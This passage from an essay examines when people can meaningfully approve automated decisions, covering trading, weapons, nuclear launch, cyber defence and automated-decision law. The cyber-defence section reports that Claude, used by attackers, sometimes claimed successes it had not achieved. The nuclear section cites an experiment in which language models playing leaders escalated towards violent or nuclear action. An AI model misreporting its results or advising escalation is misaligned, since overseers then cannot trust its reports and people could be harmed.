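The average race was worth only about £2. Dealers who lose these races recover the money by charging all their customers slightly more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the extra charge at about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade at once, by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

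The fastest trader does not always win, even in these markets. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the race losses. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because the exchange's computers took slightly longer to process it. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money, judged by the price one second later. Traders outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that others took in races. They can stay in business by setting their buying and selling prices far enough apart to cover their losses.

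Most trading happens outside races, where speed matters much less. An investor who spends a week deciding to buy a share and keeps it for ten years pays the extra half basis point but loses almost nothing else by being slow. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households need not worry about it when saving for retirement. In terms of the two-firm example, a dealer who insists on approving each price loses nearly all of these contests, while the long-term investor loses almost none. People can still decide what to own, even though competition has removed human approval at the moment of trading.

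### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, markets were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. Each minute, its program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

A program instructed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume could speed up when it should slow down. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders buy these and resell them to one another until that minute's volume reaches 200,000, the program then sells 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared.

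In the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, spent about nine minutes buying the E-Mini contracts that a fund's program was selling. Then they began selling too. The price fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. For the next minute and a half, the fast traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, under a rule designed to interrupt such cascades. The pressure to sell eased, buyers came back, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising.

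Nobody could have examined an order in those five seconds. The best time for human judgement was before 2:32, when the firm chose its instruction. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the joint report of the American futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), the same firm had carried out a sale of at least this size in the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. A simple price limit might also have stopped the program in May. Between 2:41 and 2:45, someone watching the program would have had time to notice the fall and switch the program off, though probably not to understand the cause.

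Approving individual trades would have helped much less. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so a reviewer at one of those firms would have seen nothing unusual in the firm's trades.

Human review may even have made the next stage worse. Many firms program their systems to stop when prices move too far, so that traders can find out what is happening. On 6 May many of them stopped at about the same time, leaving few buyers for individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent. A pause that covers everyone gives people time to check without causing this problem, because nobody can trade in the meantime. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule of this kind, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in June 2010. If a share's price moved by 10%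 within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a small mistake caused the loss.

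Knight was installing new software on eight computers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That computer still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that code on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old code once an order was complete, without retesting the code. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth computer, it kept sending out orders to fill them long after they were complete, resulting in 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

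Knight's staff had several chances to prevent the loss or limit it:

| When | What happened | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the old code's counter | Tested the code again or deleted it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one of the eight computers | Had a colleague check the installation |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old code | Read one and asked what it meant |
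| When the market opened at 9:30 | Senior staff saw a large, unexplained position growing | Disconnected the system |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians tried repairs while orders kept going out | Stopped trading before attempting a repair |

In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new software from the seven computers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on them too.

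Approving orders one by one would not have helped, because the 212 customer orders were genuine and spending one second on each of the resulting trades would have taken a person 46 days. But someone with the authority to disconnect the system could have saved roughly $400 million by doing so after five minutes, assuming the losses grew evenly at about $10 million a minute. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect. Its monitoring screen didn't show the limits on each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

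An automatic limit would have been faster still. The unexplained shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second.

Knight had already received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that specific problem but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. This counts against the idea that losses teach firms to keep control, at least when the losses are small enough to survive. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm in July 2013. That October, Knight agreed to pay $12 million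 to settle the SEC's charges, far less than the trading loss that led to them.

### Limits instead of approval

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed credit or capital limits, has a clearly wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The firm must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule doesn't require a person to approve any order. The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, also require limits before a trade, as well as testing, real-time monitoring, and a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders.

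Another measure that acts on the race itself is the *speed bump*, in which an exchange delays some or all incoming orders for a tiny fraction of a second. If the delay applies only to traders accepting an existing offer, a dealer has a moment to withdraw a price that news has made wrong. Several exchanges have proposed versions of this.

Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent *batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the matching ones at a single price. In the earlier example, traders who saw the news would have to outbid one another for the £10.00 share, so its price would rise towards £10.03 and the dealer would lose much less. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than her rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about one time in 10,000, so her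 extra speed would be nearly worthless. But a tenth of a second is still much too short for a person to review and approve an order.

People in trading firms have moved from approving trades to setting limits. This gives them effective control over how much the firm can lose, provided that the limits can stop orders. Knight's $2 million limit could not, so it gave only nominal control. People have almost no control over individual trades, but a trading firm's owners seldom care about any one of them. They want profit at an acceptable risk, which is easy to express in numbers. Shahidi and colleagues point out a similar difference in housing, where a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Limits suit the seller's delegate much better than the buyer's, and they would not have led the bicycle shop's agent to keep old parts.

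Someone also has to check that the limits are right, and this check can become a formality even when there is no hurry. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate without noticing that it said Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error.

Limits set by one firm also don't control how several firms' programs affect one another. The selling program on 6 May followed its instructions exactly. The exchange's pause interrupted the fall because someone there had decided in advance that trading should stop in such conditions. That decision restricted every trader's delegate, including those whose owners would have preferred to continue.

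### Shops that change prices at different speeds

Outside finance, a firm that is slower than its rivals can lose little money by it. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied hourly prices from five large online retailers and found that each changed its prices at regular intervals, some within the hour and others only once a week. The faster retailers seemed to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices. In their model, simple rules of this kind can raise prices even without collusion.

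A worked example shows what can happen to the slower firm. Two shops sell the same allergy medicine, which costs them €10 a pack. Each sells 140 packs a week, minus 10 for every euro of its own price, plus 8 for every euro of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging €20, sells 100 packs and earns €1,000. Now suppose a manager at the slow shop sets its price every Monday, while the fast shop's software can respond within the hour. The slow shop knows that the software will follow any price cut, so a cut would win it few customers. It does better by raising its price, and the software then raises the fast shop's price by less:

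| | Both set prices together | One shop is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | €20.00 | €22.35 |
| Fast shop's price | €20.00 | €20.94 |
| Slow shop's weekly profit | €1,000 | €1,038 |
| Fast shop's weekly profit | €1,000 | €1,197 |

The slow shop sells 16% fewer packs and still earns about 4% more. In the two-firm example, losing 12.4% of its business was enough to make a lone reviewer give up review, because every lost opportunity cost it the same amount and prices did not change. Here the faster shop gains the most and customers pay higher prices. The slow shop has no reason to catch up, because if it bought the same software and the two again set prices on equal terms, both would go back to earning €1,000. It could therefore keep a manager who approves each price.

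The arrangement is hard for shoppers to detect. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) imagine someone who finds the same pack of allergy tablets at $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. She buys the cheapest and thinks she has found a bargain, but all three prices may be higher than they would be without pricing algorithms.

### When AI agents do the shopping

AI agents could make speed matter in ordinary purchases, as it already does in stock trading. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents bought services from other AI agents. The buying agents tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality. If real buying agents behave like this, a seller who has a person approve each offer will lose business to worse sellers who don't. This result comes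 from a simulation with 2025 models, and developers could reduce the problem by making agents wait and compare offers.

Shahidi and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that AI agents could make some negotiations slower. People hurry negotiations partly because their time is valuable, but an agent can keep dozens open for months at little cost. In January 2026, an agent could start negotiating the rent on a holiday house for the summer of 2027, and its principal could take a day to read the final contract without losing much. Because negotiating this way costs so little, agents can also flood the other side with requests, as already happens when job seekers use AI to write hundreds of applications. Some website owners have begun charging agents for each page they read.

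Whether speed matters therefore depends partly on how the seller chooses to sell. The supplier in the purchasing example sold its discounted seals to whoever accepted first. If it had collected offers until the next morning and sold to the highest bidder, the first firm's buyer would have had time to approve a bid, and the supplier might have earned more. It would have gained less by waiting if the seals had taken up space it needed that day.

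## Weapons, nuclear launch and cyber defence

A supplier can give buyers until the next morning to bid, but a warship's crew must respond before an incoming missile arrives. If the ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 32 seconds at 850 metres a second. If eight of the faster missiles come together, a person who approves each shot has at most four seconds for each.

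Navies therefore gave their defences automatic modes long before modern AI. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at a missile without anyone approving the shot. The crew decides when to switch it on and can stop it. The decision to fire suits a machine unusually well because few other objects fly straight at a ship at a missile's speed, nobody is aboard a missile, and doing nothing may sink the ship. The danger is that the system may mistake an aircraft for a missile.

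### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a radar-seeking missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the loss, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

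On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's screens showed what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer, intending only to prepare, ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

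The person who approved the shot at the Tornado had no independent reason to believe it was right, while a person could have stopped the shot at the F/A-18 but didn't know it was coming. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If just one flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The panel recommended giving operators more control and better displays and training.

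More human control doesn't always help. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, who were also fighting small boats, reported that it was descending towards them.

### The American rule on human judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has stricter procedures for some weapons than for others:

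| Type of weapon | What a person does | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Chooses the target or group of targets | Not required |
| Autonomous with an operator supervising | Watches and can stop an attack | Not required for defending crewed bases and ships, or deployed drones, against objects such as missiles |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Required before development and again before use, with narrow exceptions for non-lethal systems |

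The missile defences fall under the exception in the middle row, which covers attacks that are "time-critical" or meant to overwhelm the defence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the US government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ from weapon to weapon, and that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control. A commander can comply by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets, which amounts to giving it a mandate. The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approval if there is an urgent military need.

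In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The document suggests that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

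In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. A Senate committee meanwhile approved a bill that would make the human-judgement rule law and specify that operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon must record how it chose its targets. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the bill's chances of passing as uncertain. She also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

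In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the competitive argument when he called military AI a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes him in its account of an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small, and some of the projects had barely begun, but the Pentagon needs people to carry out any rule about human judgement.

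### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The sources said that the check mostly consisted of making sure the target was a man, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

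The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules. The public record does not settle the dispute.

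If the officers are right, the military had time to check the names more carefully. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes one person about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take a hundred analysts a little over nine weeks. The military marked these people as suspects over weeks or months, so nobody had to decide within 32 seconds, as with a missile. The officers described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, much as the software company that doubled its output was responding to a goal set by its management. The reported check also couldn't catch the most important mistake, which was listing a man who wasn't a militant. It would only show when a listed militant was in fact a woman, so the officers had only nominal control over whether the men on the list were militants.

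Software can add checks as well as remove them. Some targeting experts in Bloomberg's report hope for programs that compare a proposed target with public maps and send anything odd to a person. Like a planted mistake, such a program would help by giving the reviewer a reason to doubt a target that otherwise looks ordinary.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine the main reason to give drones more autonomy is radio jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the drone usually misses if the enemy jams the signal during the last few hundred metres. Some drones now carry software that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and finishes the flight without him. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, writes that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from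 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates an army would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, down from five to ten.

A person still picks the target, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Bondar found that Ukraine had not yet put fully autonomous weapons into use. That may have changed since, and public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen any target, the drone can return without attacking or choose a target itself. A law requiring human approval would therefore put an army at a disadvantage wherever its enemy can jam the link, however quickly its people decide.

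### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. At a conference that ended early on 21 November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

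The members agreed instead to have a group of government experts develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. It cited a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported at the General Assembly in October.

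Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is somewhat surprising, since Ukraine is fighting with some of the most advanced drones. A protocol that Ukraine joined and Russia didn't would restrict only one side in the war.

### Why people still decide on nuclear launch

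Some of the same rivals have agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024. Their statement was not a treaty, and neither country can inspect whether the other is keeping to it. The American defence act for 2025 also sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive action by people. The Senate committee's draft would go further and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although Liang notes that it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

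The best-known example used to argue for human control dates from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at the centre that received signals from early-warning satellites when the system showed one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false signals.

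Petrov could not have launched anything, and officers above him might also have doubted the warning. But his doubt changed what he reported. He could disagree with the machine because he knew things the satellites didn't measure. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had only about a minute to decide and little information beyond what was on the screen.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch after officers have assessed the warning. Countries have kept human approval despite this pressure mainly because they gain little by skipping it. An attacker might destroy missiles in their silos before anyone decides to launch them, but submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and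 Benz, 2026) describes how the nuclear powers came to rely on this ability to strike back, called a secure second strike.

A mistaken launch, on the other hand, would be about as harmful as any mistake can be, including to the country that made it. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives a convincing false alarm once in 20 years and that officers recognise 19 out of 20 of these. A system that launched by itself would start a nuclear war by accident about once in 20 years, and one with the officers about once in 400 years. Reviewers also face this choice so rarely that they are unlikely to approve a launch out of habit.

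The Soviet Union came closest to giving up human control. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how its planners, who feared losing every leader within minutes, considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. They were unwilling to leave that decision to a machine, so they built a version called Perimeter, in which a few officers in a deep bunker would still make the final decision.

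The promise to keep people in control of the launch leaves room for AI in every step before it. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear communications to a wider network in which AI analyses incoming information. A president who has ten minutes and sees only what such a system selects may have less information than Petrov had. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, because those models are now old and the crises were invented, but it does show that a system that usually gives peaceful advice may sometimes advise the opposite.

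### Flash wars and agreements between rivals

Scharre worries about a *flash war*, in which two countries' automated forces respond to each other and escalate faster than people can step in. He compares it to the Flash Crash, in which prices recovered after the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. No similar institution could stop two armies at once.

If accidents of this kind harm both sides, each state is better off when its adversary keeps people in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state which automates its border forces gains an advantage worth 3 over a rival that doesn't, and that the rival loses 3. If both automate, the advantages cancel out. Each state that automates also adds a 2% yearly chance of an accidental war that would cost each side 100, or 2 on average. One state's payoffs are then:

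| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human control | 0 | −5 |
| State automates | +1 | −4 |

A state gains 5 points if its rival keeps human control, whether or not the state does the same. Three of those points come from the rival being weaker, which no rival will accept without something in return. The other two come from a lower risk of accidental war, which benefits the rival equally, so both sides can gain from an agreement. Without one, each state does better by automating, and both end up with a payoff of −4.

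If the yearly chance of accidental war were 4%, a state that automated would lose 4 on average from accidents and gain 3 from the advantage, so neither state would automate, even without an agreement. Nuclear launch is probably like this, because the damage would be so great and the advantage so small that each side has its own reason to keep people in control. The statement in Lima mostly confirmed what both were already doing. For drones and missile defences, a state may well judge that the advantage is worth the risk.

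A state would also need to know whether its rival was keeping its promise. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No instrument can show whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step after the inspectors had left. Fujimoto and Benz don't think AI research can yet provide a test that experts would generally accept.

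They suggest that the time may not be right for formal limits and discuss confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Scharre proposes rules, similar to traffic rules, that would make each side's machines predictable to the other. For example, two navies could agree that their drones will not fire first. If a drone did, the other side would know that something had gone wrong, and its commanders would have a reason to call before shooting back.

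### Approval in cyber defence

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, although cyberattacks can develop much faster than a battle. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and at its busiest made thousands of requests, often several a second. Human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move on to the next stage and which data to take.

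The attackers kept people in charge of a few large decisions, as many users of coding agents do. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the operators needed to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to verify its account. Attackers using the more capable models of 2026 may need to make fewer of these decisions.

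Defenders have less choice about the pace. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in 2025 that the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. AI can also help to fix flaws quickly. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per fix. A software maker can test such a fix before releasing it, and a person can review it if the flaw is not yet public, but an attack in progress leaves less time for these checks.

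Whether a defender should wait for approval depends mostly on what a false alarm would cost. Suppose that disconnecting an employee's laptop by mistake costs €200 in lost work, while an attack that spreads from it costs €1 million. Disconnecting it at once is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about one in 5,000. Few alarms are less reliable than that, so there is no good reason to wait for a person. Now suppose that shutting down a hospital's patient records by mistake costs €2 million, and a successful attack costs €10 million. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack is above about one in six, and a doctor or engineer may know whether the attack is real. If she can answer within ten minutes, it may well be worth asking her, unless most of the damage would happen in that time.

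Automatic defences can do a lot of damage when one mistake reaches every computer at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike has since sent such updates to a small group of computers first and to the rest in stages, which delays protection for most customers but gives its engineers time to stop a bad update.

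## What the laws on automated decisions require and achieve

No law requires a person to approve the purchasing firms' orders for seals. Laws that require human review mostly protect people whom a machine judges, such as loan applicants, health insurance claimants and workers who might lose their jobs. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer loses some interest income, but the customer may lose a house, so without a legal requirement the lender will check less than the customer would want.

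### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

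Under these exceptions, a person reviews a decision only after it takes effect, and only if someone asks. A lender can refuse a hundred people overnight and pay staff to reconsider the five who object. This right of appeal barely slows the lender, and it corrects mistakes only for the people who use it.

The word "solely" also seems to let a firm avoid the rule easily by placing an employee between the software and the customer. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, the company gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the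 lending decisions.

The German court that heard OQ's case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the score to her. SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing, and the bank didn't know how the scoring worked. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds firms whether or not anyone complains.

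The judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that they worked from the German court's description of what banks do. After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that scores were important but did not usually decide the outcome alone. If that is wrong, a refused applicant would struggle to prove it, since she can't see how the bank made its decision.

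### When a person's approval doesn't count

Europe's data protection authorities had already warned in their 2018 guidelines that a firm can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. This is very close to the distinction between nominal and effective control.

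A Dutch appeal court applied the same idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The company argued that two members of a specialist team had to agree on each closure, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge, and it described their part as little more than symbolic.

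### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A firm that uses the system must assign this job to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it.

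Most of Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions. Under this article alone, a lender could let each score take effect at once while an employee watched the totals and could stop the system. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weak too. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act puts this duty mainly on the maker, although much of the bias comes from working conditions the maker doesn't control. A reviewer with fifty more files to read that morning gains little from knowing that she is prone to the bias. Mitchell and colleagues likewise find that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, but offer little on whether anyone can realistically do it for each decision.

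One part of Article 14 does require approval before action. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a list, at least two trained people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose the cameras raise 100 false alarms and each checker wrongly confirms 30% of them. If the two judge independently, both will confirm about 9. If the second always agrees with the first, they will confirm 30, as many as one person working alone. The Act's preamble suggests that a log recording both verifications could be enough, but the log would look the same whether or not the second checker judged independently. EU or national law can also lift the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes may deprive someone of liberty.

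Lenders and employers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), an EU regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed the duties for hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products that the Act covers through EU product safety law will begin on 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already in use when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs its scoring program in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

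### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since early 2026, British firms have been able to make significant decisions about people by machine alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. They no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Whoever judges this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. Ministers can further define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation.

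California has been adding requirements for one kind of decision at a time. Under a law in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and her doctor's recommendation. An insurer's software may still approve a claim without human review, so the requirement adds little delay because it slows only refusals.

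In September 2026 California also banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. That bill would have required employers who relied mainly on software for a dismissal to first have a person gather and examine other information about the worker. Without such a duty, a ban on firing by AI "alone" leaves the same loophole as the word "solely" in Article 22.

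California's privacy regulator has the most explicit test of what a reviewer must do. Its rules on automated decisions, which firms must follow from January 2027, apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To fall outside the rules, a firm needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person to decide, but the regulator narrowed it in 2025 after businesses and Governor Newsom objected.

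### A lender that confirms 99% of scores

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day. A program scores each one and recommends accepting or refusing it. An employee spends eight seconds on each file, a little over two hours in total, and agrees with the program 990 times.

The 99% figure doesn't settle whether the score decides the outcome. In the SCHUFA case, the court considered what happened to people with low scores, and this depends on how many of them there are and which files the employee changes:

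| Refusals the program recommends | The ten changes she makes | Low-scoring applicants the lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All turn refusals into acceptances | 90% |
| 20 | All turn refusals into acceptances | 50% |
| 100 | All turn acceptances into refusals | 100% |

In the second row she overturns half of the refusals, which is strong evidence that her judgement matters. In the third row a low score always means refusal, and her review only makes the lender stricter. An average of eight seconds per file can mislead in the same way, because she may have spent ten minutes on each of a few doubtful files and a second or two on the rest.

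Now assume the worst case for the lender, in which the program recommends 100 refusals, she spends eight seconds on every file, and almost no low-scoring applicant gets a loan. The laws then give different results:

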